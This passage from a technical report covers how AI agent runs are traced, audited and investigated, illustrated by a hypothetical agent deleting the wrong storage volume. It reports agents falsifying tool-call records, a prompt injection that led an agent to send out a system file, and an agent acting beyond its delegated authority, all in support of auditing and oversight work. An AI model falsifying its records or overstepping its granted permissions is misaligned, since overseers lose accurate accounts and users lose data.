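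Langfuse, another tool for tracing language models, also received Groves's lowest rating. Its adapter replaces the `gen_ai` names with Langfuse's own, and Groves found no public mapping for version 1.37 of the conventions, which introduced structured messages in 2025. A company can use Langfuse to examine a run, but if it exports the data for a regulator or an outside expert, the recipient will need to know what Langfuse's names mean.

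Products also differ in what they record by default and how they join related traces:

- LiteLLM's older tracing puts the request and response on the span for the gateway's incoming request, and since version 1.81.0 it has had no separate span for the model call unless the operator asks for one. Dana's stale line would probably be in the trace, but in a place where a search of `chat` spans would miss it.
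- Honeycomb, a monitoring service, groups traces by conversation and requires every span to have a conversation identifier. OpenTelemetry requires the identifier only when it is available. If the harness gave B a new identifier because B had its own context, Honeycomb might show A and B as two unrelated conversations.
- OpenLIT, according to Groves, puts tool calls on the parent span as attributes instead of giving each its own span. In Dana's run, the deletion would then have no start and end time of its own.

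Groves also notes that many companies write their own tracing code, which ranges from perfect to "wildly off". Wrong names seldom cause an error message. Instead, a dashboard shows zero, and an investigator searching for deletions might conclude there were none.

Groves recommends looking at the raw spans and using Weaver, OpenTelemetry's program for checking attributes against the official list. Weaver can find a misspelt name, but it won't report that the text of notes.md is missing, because recording content is optional. A company should also test its tracing with a harmless copy of a run like Dana's. Its staff can then check whether they can find the text that A read, the name of the volume B deleted, and the connection between A and B.

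### The case for building on tracing

OpenTelemetry's main advantage is that companies already use it. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the project, gave it "graduated" status, its highest maturity level, in May 2026. Groves lists agent frameworks from Microsoft, Amazon and Pydantic that produce OpenTelemetry spans without an extra library, and Apache Camel added them in September. A company that already traces its website can send an agent's spans through the same system, with the same rules for removing personal data. The company would have to build or adopt new software to get an event log like ActiveGraph's.

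Tracing can also follow an action beyond the harness. The event log of Dana's run ended with the hosting service's reply, "success". If the company ran and traced its own storage service, the trace could also record which volume the service deleted and whether it made a backup first. An outside hosting company would probably not share its spans, but it could find its own record of the deletion if it logged the trace identifier from the request header, much as shared identifiers helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations.

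Some tracing software works from outside the agent's code. OpenTelemetry (2026) announced version 1.0.0 of a tool that traces Linux programs without changes to their source code. If B had deleted vol-7 with a script, this tool might have recorded the script's web request.

Keeping everything may take less storage than operators expect. At the median size of the OpenHands conversations, a company with 10,000 runs per day would store about 3.8 gigabytes daily. Traces would need more because they repeat the message history, unless the company stored each message once and put references on the spans. Protecting the personal data in those messages is harder than finding space for them. Storing the messages separately from the spans helps, because engineers can then see times and errors without having access to the conversations.

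A trace could contain most of what an investigator would find in an event log if it included full content, agent runs were not sampled, headers were unbroken and custom fields recorded approvals. It would still be less reliable as a complete record, because the agent keeps running when tracing fails. A library also normally sends a span only after the operation finishes, so a crash can destroy the record of the step in progress. OpenTelemetry warned in November that an empty dashboard may mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A separate inventory of runs would at least let an investigator see that Dana's run took place and that its trace was missing.

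## Experiments on finding the faulty step in an agent's record

Even with a complete trace of Dana's run, an investigator would have to work out which step went wrong. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well language models can do this. They give a model the record of a failed run and ask it to identify which agent caused the failure and at which step, a task they call failure attribution. A few of these experiments vary the record while keeping the run the same, so they offer some evidence on what a record should contain.

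### The two benchmarks that defined the task

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems that had failed to answer a question. Most of the logs have ten steps or fewer and come from systems that an algorithm assembled, each for a single question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps. The logs contain what each agent wrote but not the input it received.

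The right answer in Who&When is the "decisive error". Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τₜ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step *t*. A mistake at step *t* is decisive if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τₜ) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the answer. Three experts spent 84 hours in total reading the logs and applying this definition. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. They had divided the logs among themselves, so there is no figure for how often two experts independently chose the same step.

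GPT-4o named the agent at fault in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the faulty step most often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but still only 14.2% of the time. On the short logs, it found the faulty step in about 13% of cases when it read everything at once, below the 19% expected from random guessing.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could find errors in 148 OpenInference traces from agents that answered research questions or repaired software. Four annotators marked all the errors they found, 841 in total, and recorded the category and span of each. Deshpande and colleagues describe the annotators' agreement on a separate set of 63 traces as high. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research traces and 5% on the software traces for category and location jointly. Some models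 could not read the longest traces, because a single trace could run to millions of tokens.

The errors in TRAIL did not necessarily cause harm. About 42% are badly formatted outputs or failures to follow an instruction, such as printing more text than the prompt allowed. A complete list of such errors would help a developer improve an agent, but an investigator would still have to decide which ones led to the harm.

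### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 46% of the short Who&When logs when it read each log in one go, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score on the full benchmark. In its method, a language model marks which steps used the results of earlier ones, lists suspicious steps, traces the effects of each through the rest of the run and then chooses one. With GLM-5.2, the method identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. On logs of 33 to 130 steps, it found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. Its answer was within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of all cases, but three steps either way can cover most of a ten-step log.

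DeFA scored 80.3% on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators inserted an error at a step they chose. Inserted errors seem easier to find. GLM-5.2 scored about 70% on these runs just by reading the whole log, compared with 18% on the original benchmark. The newer benchmark also contains clues that a real failure would lack. In the runs of one agent, which plays text games, the insertion left no reasoning text after the faulty step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that choosing the last step with reasoning finds the error in 99.7% of those runs. An investigator with a long record of a real failure can probably expect accuracy closer to 17% than to 80%.

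### Removing parts of the record

Few experiments vary the record while keeping the run fixed, although any claim that one data model is better for investigators depends on them.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems with the full input to every model call. They also kept what they call metadata, which includes the task, the agents' configuration, and the system's design and code. They then removed parts of this record and had an agent running on GPT-4o look for the cause:

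| Record | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Removing both lowered accuracy on the exact step by 13 percentage points, or about 29 of the 220 runs. Chen and colleagues present this as a 76% improvement from full records. The ratio is correct but could give the impression that full records solve the problem, when the agent still missed the step in 70% of runs with everything available. GPT-4o was already an old model, so a newer one might gain more or less from the same inputs.

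The agent could also rerun part of the system. It proposed up to three suspect steps, changed the input at each to avoid the suspected mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved. This raised the score from 30% to 33%, a gain of about seven runs. An investigator who forks a run many times and follows each fork to the end would have stronger evidence, but would need to know which step to fork from.

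*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests a fault much like the one in Dana's run. Its software generates runs in which several components update a record, such as a customer's order. At one step, the software inserts a valid reference that points to the wrong record, sometimes because it is out of date. Several steps later, another component looks up the reference, and the update succeeds on the wrong record. A check at the end reports the mismatch.

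Zhu and Pu gave five models the records of 216 faulty runs and 96 normal ones. With the full record, the models identified the step that introduced the fault in 34% to 97% of the faulty runs, depending on the model. Zhu and Pu then kept only general fields that fit OpenTelemetry's conventions. The models still distinguished failed runs from normal ones almost perfectly, but found the origin of the fault in at most 0.5% of cases. In 99% of cases they picked the incorrect update itself instead of the step that led to it. In Dana's run, that would mean picking B's deletion and missing the notes.

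Zhu and Pu's version of OpenTelemetry leaves out the reference that the agent chose, but a real trace with full message content would probably include it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about traces that record little content, as OpenTelemetry's do by default, and does not show that OpenTelemetry is unsuitable for investigations.

In a further test on 144 of the faulty runs, they removed one kind of information at a time:

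| Information removed | Origin found, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 40–100% |
| The reference the agent chose | 0% |
| What each reference pointed to, and the documents retrieved | 9–66% |
| Links between steps | 56–100% |
| Tool inputs and results, and changes of state | 81–100% |
| Expected and actual outcome | 40–99% |
| Error status | 41–100% |

The content of the decision mattered most. The links between steps, which give a trace its tree structure, mattered far less, perhaps because the steps were still in order. Removing the tool and state details left four of the five models at least as accurate as before, so extra detail can distract a reader from the origin of the mistake. An investigator may still need tool results, though, because the information about the mistake was elsewhere in the record in these runs, while in Dana's run the stale line reached A as a tool result.

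The score of exactly zero is also partly due to the experiment's design. Zhu and Pu generated the faulty runs in pairs that differed only in where the fault began. Without the chosen reference, the two records in a pair were identical, so no reader could have judged more than half of the records correctly. The models did even worse because they nearly always chose the later step that looked up the reference.

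They did find a similar effect in real failures. The same five models read 218 of Chen and colleagues' runs and found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of them when the text was present, and in none when it was redacted.

Zhu and Pu also gave the models pairs of identical records in which the fault began at different steps, and told them to say the evidence was insufficient if it did not identify a single step. Claude Opus 5 still named one step in 12.5% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. Telling the models to first rule out other explanations reduced the rate to zero for Claude and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also raised the share of answerable cases that GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer from 24% to 34%. An investigator who gives a model an incomplete record could therefore get a definite answer that the evidence does not support.

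### A flat log or a graph

Bakish and colleagues kept the runs and the model fixed and changed how they presented the log. Claude Opus 5 read 125 of the short Who&When logs in five forms:

| Form of the record | Exact step found |
|---|---|
| Plain log | 58 (46.4%) |
| Consecutive steps by the same agent grouped together | 61 (48.8%) |
| Groups linked in a graph, with notes on what each received, produced and passed on | 65 (52.0%) |
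| A graph whose groups and links a model chose for each run, read all at once | 63 (50.4%) |
| The same graph, read by an agent that could follow links and open the log | 69 (55.2%) |

The total gain is 11 logs, and neighbouring rows differ by two to six logs, so chance could explain some of those differences. Grouping the steps without changing the text had a much larger effect on two older models. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 21% to 48% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 20% to 45%. On the longer Magentic-One logs, the complete method with Opus 5 found the faulty step in only 29% of cases.

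Deng and colleagues measured a larger effect across all 184 logs. DeFA's score fell from 52.7% (97 logs) to 36.4% (67 logs) without the two graphs it builds. When they kept the same suspicious steps but left the links between them out of the final decision, the score fell to 40.2%. So knowing how one step affected another seems to help, at least when a language model is reading the log.

In both experiments, however, a model inferred the links from an ordinary log after the run, as AgentTrails does. Neither tested a PROV graph recorded during the run, so the results are not evidence that a harness should record one. Bakish and colleagues' model added a link only where a later step reused earlier work in a way connected with the failure, whereas a recorded graph would link each model call to its whole context.

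None of these experiments compares an event log, a PROV graph and an OpenTelemetry trace recorded from the same runs. Language models read the records, so the effect on human investigators is also unknown. Wang and colleagues surveyed 26 benchmarks and data sets and found none that evaluates the complete chain of provenance. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) argues that a useful trace must include the delegation of work between agents and the decisions of guardrails, which are software that blocks forbidden actions. That is plausible, but none of the experiments above removed approvals or permissions to measure their effect.

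### What "the step that caused the failure" means

A score for finding the right step depends on which step counts as right. In Dana's run, there are at least three reasonable answers:

| Definition of the cause | Step in Dana's run |
|---|---|
| The event that introduced the fault, as in Zhu and Pu's test | Reading notes.md, which brought the stale line into A's context |
| The earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure, as in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark | A's order to B, which A gave without checking what vol-7 contained |
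| The first point at which no possible continuation could succeed, as in Chen and colleagues' benchmark | B's deletion of vol-7, since B could have refused or asked until then |

People applying the same definition can still choose different steps. Reading a file is not normally a mistake, but an expert who thinks A should have asked the hosting service instead would call it the decisive error. Chen and colleagues also consider the agents' roles. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent assigned to check facts misses it, they blame the checker. B would therefore be to blame if it had been instructed to verify every deletion, but an investigator could reasonably blame A if B's job was only to carry out orders. The choice could have legal consequences if different companies supplied the two agents.

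Experts disagree about such cases. Before discussion, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement looks weaker in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which three experts each labeled all 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked as a cause, all three experts marked 16%, exactly two marked 28%, and only one marked the other 56%. The experts disagreed partly about strategy. For example, an expert who thought the agents should search the web first might object to a step that another expert accepted.

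These experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement may concern minor errors rather than the main cause. Still, a benchmark that accepts only one answer per run will count some defensible answers as wrong. DeFA's 52.7% may therefore understate how often its answers are reasonable, but measuring by how much would require several independent labels for each log.

Naming a single step also fails to explain a fault that lies outside the agents' actions. If the harness let B delete a volume without confirmation, the cause is a missing check, which has no entry in the log. *CARE* (2026) describes a broader approach, used in a system for improving customer-service agents. For each failure, the system collects the transcript, the prompts, the tool definitions and any recent changes to them. Where possible, it reruns the case, changing only the model, the instructions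 or the tools each time. If this does not isolate a cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown", an option that an investigator also needs.

### From failed tasks to harmful incidents

These benchmarks mostly concern wrong answers and unsuccessful repairs, but an agent can cause harm while completing its task. Suppose A had also deleted some unneeded staging files and freed the space Dana wanted. If *Z* recorded only failure at the task, it would be 0, and there would be no failure to explain.

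An investigator could keep Zhang and colleagues' definition but replace *Z* with *H*, which is 1 if the run destroyed data that the agent had no permission to delete. The decisive error would then be the earliest mistake whose correction changes *H* from 1 to 0. The answer would depend on what Dana had authorised, which the benchmarks' records do not cover.

The near-perfect detection in Zhu and Pu's experiment is especially unlikely to carry over, because their runs ended with a check that compared the intended record with the one that changed, while in Dana's run every call returned success. Once somebody notices the harm, an investigator knows what outcome to explain, which a monitor does not. Similar knowledge helped in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the agent found 30% of faulty steps when it had the correct answer or test result and 26% when it did not.

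Real incidents can also be much harder to diagnose than the benchmark failures. The longest Who&When logs have 130 steps, while many transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face contained millions of tokens. In some of those transcripts, the agents had falsified tool-call records, and the benchmarks do not test for deliberately false entries. Some causes extend over a whole run. Anthropic attributed Mythos 5's behaviour partly to recklessness, and correcting one reckless step might only have delayed the harm until the next one.

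Readers need the text of the inputs and decisions, because they cannot explain an action from a missing document, whether the task failed or succeeded. This finding is the most likely to apply beyond these experiments, and the accuracy figures are much less likely to. For now, a model's answer is better treated as a suggestion about where to look. In and colleagues found that combining answers from models of different families ranked suspect steps better than repeated answers from one model. On the longer logs, the best combination scored 0.50 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for the best single model and 0.13 for random guessing. An investigator could use such a ranking to choose which steps to read closely and which to test by forking the run.

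## An IETF audit proposal and tamper-evident records

An investigator who finds the step where Dana's run went wrong may still not know whether B had permission to delete vol-7 or whether anyone has since changed the record. The data models described so far leave both matters largely to the developer. Several proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, are meant to cover both.

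### The proposal and its standing

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, May 2026) proposed a common way for users' software, agents and outside services to keep records that an auditor could later join together. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit and that expires after six months. The May version expired in November, but a second version, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (September 2026), is valid until 11 March 2027.

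The draft is an individual submission, not the work of an IETF working group. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), Kühlewind asked the IETF to hold a session about forming such a group. Kühlewind listed existing standards for most of what the group would need, and only the data model for the records would be entirely new. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

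A related draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), describes how agents can prove their identity and obtain permissions using existing standards. People from Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and the identity company Okta helped write the July text. By September an IETF working group had adopted it under a new name, AIMS. This gives it higher standing, but it too is still a draft.

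### Four types of record

Kühlewind and Birkholz distinguish two classes of interaction. User-facing interactions include prompts, approvals and refusals. System-facing interactions include tool calls, requests to outside services and the delegation of work to other agents. An auditor needs records of both to compare what a person asked for with what happened. The draft has four record types:

| Record type | Content | Example from Dana's run |
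|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | Dana's request to free space on staging |
| Action | A tool or service call, recorded where it took effect | The deletion of vol-7 |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The authority B received from A |
| Authorization transition | A change in permissions, such as an approval or an expiry | A's permission to delete staging volumes |

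Each participant records its own part, so no single party has to observe everything. A separate auditing service signs the records and can register them in a transparency log, which is append-only and issues a receipt for each entry. A record can also carry an attestation. The strongest attestations are evidence of what software was running when the participant made the record.

The draft is inconsistent about who writes action records. In one place the agent generates them, while in another the service records the request it observed, "not as reported by the Agent". This matters because a record from A's harness would be based only on the hosting service's reply.

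Each request carries an audit context, in a header or inside the access token, to connect records across companies. The context contains identifiers like those in an OpenTelemetry header, along with the acting party, the party it acts for, and the chain of delegation so far. Dana's request would start the trace, and B's request to the hosting service would carry the chain Dana, A, B. If the service stored this context with its record of the deletion, an auditor could follow the identifiers from vol-7 back to Dana's words.

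The September version adds an example involving several companies. A user asks for a cheap flight, and the request is handled by the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. With linked records, the user could find out which agent was at fault and whom to ask for a refund.

The same identifiers reveal to each company who took part earlier and roughly how large the task was. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest a company could replace the chain with an opaque identifier before a request leaves its systems and keep the key in its own audit store. The hosting service would then need the company's cooperation to learn that B had acted for A.

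### Authority as a changing state

Permissions can change during a run, such as when a person approves an extra action, a grant expires, or an agent passes on only part of its authority. The draft records each change with the old permissions, the new ones, the trigger and the person or agent responsible. Replaying the changes in order gives the permissions in force at any moment, just as event sourcing computes any other state. A delegation record also has a scope and an expiry time, which PROV's actedOnBehalfOf lacks.

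The draft's own example records, which share a trace identifier, illustrate the checks an auditor could make. Read as a single run, they contain two apparent violations:

- At 10:00, an agent creates a calendar event under a permission to write to the calendar. According to the authorization record, the user approved that permission only at 10:02.
- At 10:01, the same agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email, although no record shows that the agent had this permission itself.

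Kühlewind and Birkholz meant the examples to illustrate formats, not to form a consistent run. In a real run, an auditor would need to find out whether the agent exceeded its authority or the record was missing some grants.

### Whether B had permission to delete vol-7

The hosting service accepted B's access token, so B had the technical ability to delete vol-7. That does not mean Dana had passed on the authority to do so. Surapani and colleagues relate such cases to the confused deputy problem, in which a go-between uses authority that the person who made the request may not have for that operation. To settle the matter, an investigator would need records like these:

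| Record | Written by | Necessary content |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The interface Dana used | Her exact words and her login |
| Grant to A | Authorization server, which issues permissions | Permission to delete volumes labelled "staging", who approved it, and when it began and expired |
| Delegation to B | Authorization server | The part of A's authority that B received |
| Deletion | Hosting service | The name vol-7, B's token, the time, and the volume's label at that moment |

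If the label was "production", B had no permission to delete vol-7. The label is easy to overlook because it describes the volume rather than the agents' actions. Without it, however, an investigator who knows that B was allowed to delete staging volumes cannot tell whether vol-7 was one. If the hosting service had also labelled vol-7 as staging, B would have acted within its grant, and the fault would lie in the company's labelling.

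The example scopes in the IETF draft, such as `calendar.write`, name a kind of operation but not its object. A grant of `volume.delete` would have covered every volume, so the investigator would have to rely on interpreting Dana's words. AIMS has a similar gap. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), the seven minimum audit fields in AIMS include the action requested but not arguments such as an email's recipient. A log that recorded that B deleted a volume, but not which volume, could therefore meet the minimum.

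Zhao recommends fixing five things before anyone reads the evidence: the policy, the period, the necessary records, who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict on a claim is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". In an invented case, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log has a confirmation from the chat window and the mail gateway's log has the delivery, but the authorization server's log has no matching grant. This contradicts the claim if the server's log is complete. For another email, the server's log for that hour was lost, so the verdict is "undecidable".

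Similarly, a click on "OK" in a chat window would not prove that Dana had authorised the deletion of vol-7. AIMS states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The investigator would also need to know what the window displayed when she clicked. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes pairing a signed record of the exact request that was authorised with a record of what the software then sent. If Dana had approved the deletion of vol-3 but the harness had requested the deletion of vol-7, the two records would not match.

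### How a hash chain works

Records of authority are of little use if somebody can rewrite them unnoticed. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ),

where *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry and H is the hash function. Real systems commonly use SHA-256, which is impractical to calculate by hand, so the example below uses a toy function. Count *a* as 1, *b* as 2 and so on up to *z* as 26, take digits at face value, and add up the characters of the entry. Then add 31 times the previous hash and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

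| Entry | Text | Sum of characters | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free staging | 111 | 31 × 0 + 111 = 111 | 111 |
| 2 | delete vol-7 | 107 | 31 × 111 + 107 = 3,548 | 557 |
| 3 | success | 89 | 31 × 557 + 89 = 17,356 | 407 |

Suppose somebody later changes entry 2 to "check vol-7", so that B appears to have disobeyed A. The characters now add up to 86, and the hash should be 536 (the remainder of 3,527), but the log still contains 557. If they also change the stored hash to 536, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose hash should now be 753 instead of 407.

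The toy function would miss some changes, because rearranging a text's letters doesn't change their sum. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a rival Internet-Draft, applies hash chains to agent logs. Each record contains the SHA-256 hash of the complete previous record. A verifier recomputes the hashes and marks the log as tampered with at the first mismatch. For high-risk systems, the recorder must also write one entry before and another after any action that changes something outside the agent. An investigator could then distinguish the decision to allow the deletion of vol-7 from the later report that it succeeded.

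Sharif's format keeps only hashes of the agent's inputs, outputs and reasoning, to protect personal data. An investigator with a copy of notes.md could check whether it matched what A had read, but could not recover the stale line from the hash. The company would have to keep the text in a separate system, which Sharif allows. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) instead defines signed records that include messages, tool calls, results and any available reasoning text. Kühlewind and Birkholz name this format as the main candidate for their interaction records.

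Other rival drafts include *AGTP-LOG* (2026), in which the log's operator, rather than the agent, signs the entries, and *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which is meant to give regulators proof.

### What a hash chain cannot detect

If entry 3 disappears from the log above, the first two entries still match their hashes. An auditor would notice the loss only with a copy of the latest hash, 407, kept outside the log. The same is true if somebody with full control of the log rewrites it and recomputes every hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents that therefore provides a way to copy the latest hash to outside storage. If the company does this once a day, up to a day's entries are not covered by the outside copy.

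The outside copy has to be beyond the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an operator keeps a tamper-evident log in its own systems, an auditor still has to trust the operator.

A chain also does not reveal an event that the software never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering entries separately for each channel, such as model calls or tool calls, so that an omission leaves a visible gap. This works only for events that pass through a numbered channel.

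An intact chain also doesn't mean that the entries were true when the software wrote them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with aider, a programming agent. They added a hash chain to its harness and deliberately made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

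Harnesses can also leave events out of the record without anyone interfering. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the rejected reply nor its own rejection. This or a similar gap appeared in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The remaining record looked complete, so a reader could not tell that the model had requested any other calls.

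### Where a recorder can sit

Sharif allows agents with little or no verified identity to write their own records, but recommends an independent recorder for the rest. Each possible position has different blind spots:

| Position | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The model's context and replies, tool calls, results, and approvals given through the harness | What a script did after it started, and whether an outside service reported truthfully |
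| Gateway between the agent and outside services | Each request that passes through it, including its arguments and access token | Local actions, requests sent by another route, and usually the reason for a request |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections on that machine | What happened on other machines, and usually the reason for an action |
| The service acted upon | The change that took place and the token used | The agent's instructions, context and reasoning |

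In Dana's run, a gateway would have captured the request that connects the harness's log to the hosting service's record of the deletion.

Most published measurements of overhead concern the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) rates only eBPF, among the approaches it compares, as fully meeting its criteria for efficiency, visibility and safety.

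AgentSight captures the text that passes between the harness and the model, along with the programs, files and network connections the agent uses. To link a model's reply to later events, it checks whether a program descends from the agent's process, whether the event follows the reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the two share text, such as a file name. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and condensed 521 events to 37.

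AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without it, and the 4.9% slowdown was about one second. Some of the slowdown may be ordinary variation in how quickly the model replied.

A time window is less useful when an action happens long after the reply that led to it. Suppose B had written a script, cleanup.py, and the machine's scheduler had run it an hour later. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) marks every file that the agent's programs write and every program that later reads a marked file, so the scheduled script could still be traced to the agent. Like PROV's "used", the mark shows only a possible influence.

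Agent-Warden increased running times by 0.2% to 3.5%. It tracks programs and ordinary files but not network traffic, so it would not record the script's request to the hosting service. It also depends on a trustworthy kernel, which Cui and colleagues assume.

### Agreement between independent records

A valid signature on an entry in the harness's log shows that the entry came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since. The signature would still be valid if the harness had recorded the wrong volume. A matching entry from the hosting service is stronger evidence because both records would have to contain the same mistake for the volume to be wrong.

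Suppose the harness and the hosting service each record one deletion in 100 incorrectly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same deletion only once in 10,000 deletions (0.01 × 0.01), and they will record the same wrong volume even less often. Signing the harness's log does not lower its error rate of one in 100.

This works only if the records are independent. If the hosting service copies Dana's name from a header that the harness wrote, both records that name her come from one source. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not help if all the participants collude or if a service refuses to record what it did.

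Dai and colleagues measured how well a second record can expose alterations to the first. Their test environment kept its own ledger of the programs that ran and the messages between harness and model. Software then compared this ledger with the harness's record, treating items found only in the ledger as omissions and items found only in the record as fabrications. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of 84 unaltered ones. With a sample of that size, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The alterations were also artificial, with one change per record.

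Language models that had only the harness's record did much worse. On a different set of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Giving models the ledger as well barely changed how often they found the fault in a run, so the ledger was mainly useful for checking the record.

None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A company can partly check its harness logs by comparing them with the logs of the services its agents use. For Dana's run, an investigator would compare all the deletions that the hosting service recorded under B's token with all those in the harness's log. A deletion that only the hosting service recorded might have come from a script, or from someone else using the token. One that appeared only in the harness's log might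 have failed, or the service's log might be incomplete.

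## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged and kept

Most of the records described so far are optional for a company that runs an agent. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make some logging compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act lets companies choose their data model. Under a July 2026 amendment, the logging duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

### Logs and how long to keep them

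The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- monitoring by the provider once the system is on the market;
- monitoring by the deployer while the system is in use.

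The provider is the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both.

Article 12 lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For any other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

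Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep these logs, and *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. In Dana's run, those would include the harness's log but not the hosting service's record of the deletion, because the hosting service neither provided nor deployed the agents. A contract might cover that record. Article 25, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires a company that supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the provider.

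### Reporting a serious incident

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes the definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

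The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may file an incomplete first report, which helps when investigators are still reading transcripts.

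The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who rewrote the harness during the investigation might break this rule, but running forks on a separate copy would leave the original unchanged.

Article 73 does not explicitly require routine log deletion to stop. For some systems, the EU's AI Office can require this, because the 2026 amendments let it order a company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. The AI Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most others, including an agent that one company builds on another company's model.

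The AI Office has five years to penalise an infringement, but a company may be free to delete the relevant logs after six months, and a retention order can only preserve records that still exist. The reporting deadline also depends on when somebody notices the harm. Suppose Dana's agents were part of a high-risk system and B deleted vol-7 on 10 January 2028. If nobody tried to open the lost files until August, the company could have deleted the run's log in July and would still have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it.

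### Which agents the duties cover

The amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The logging and retention duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

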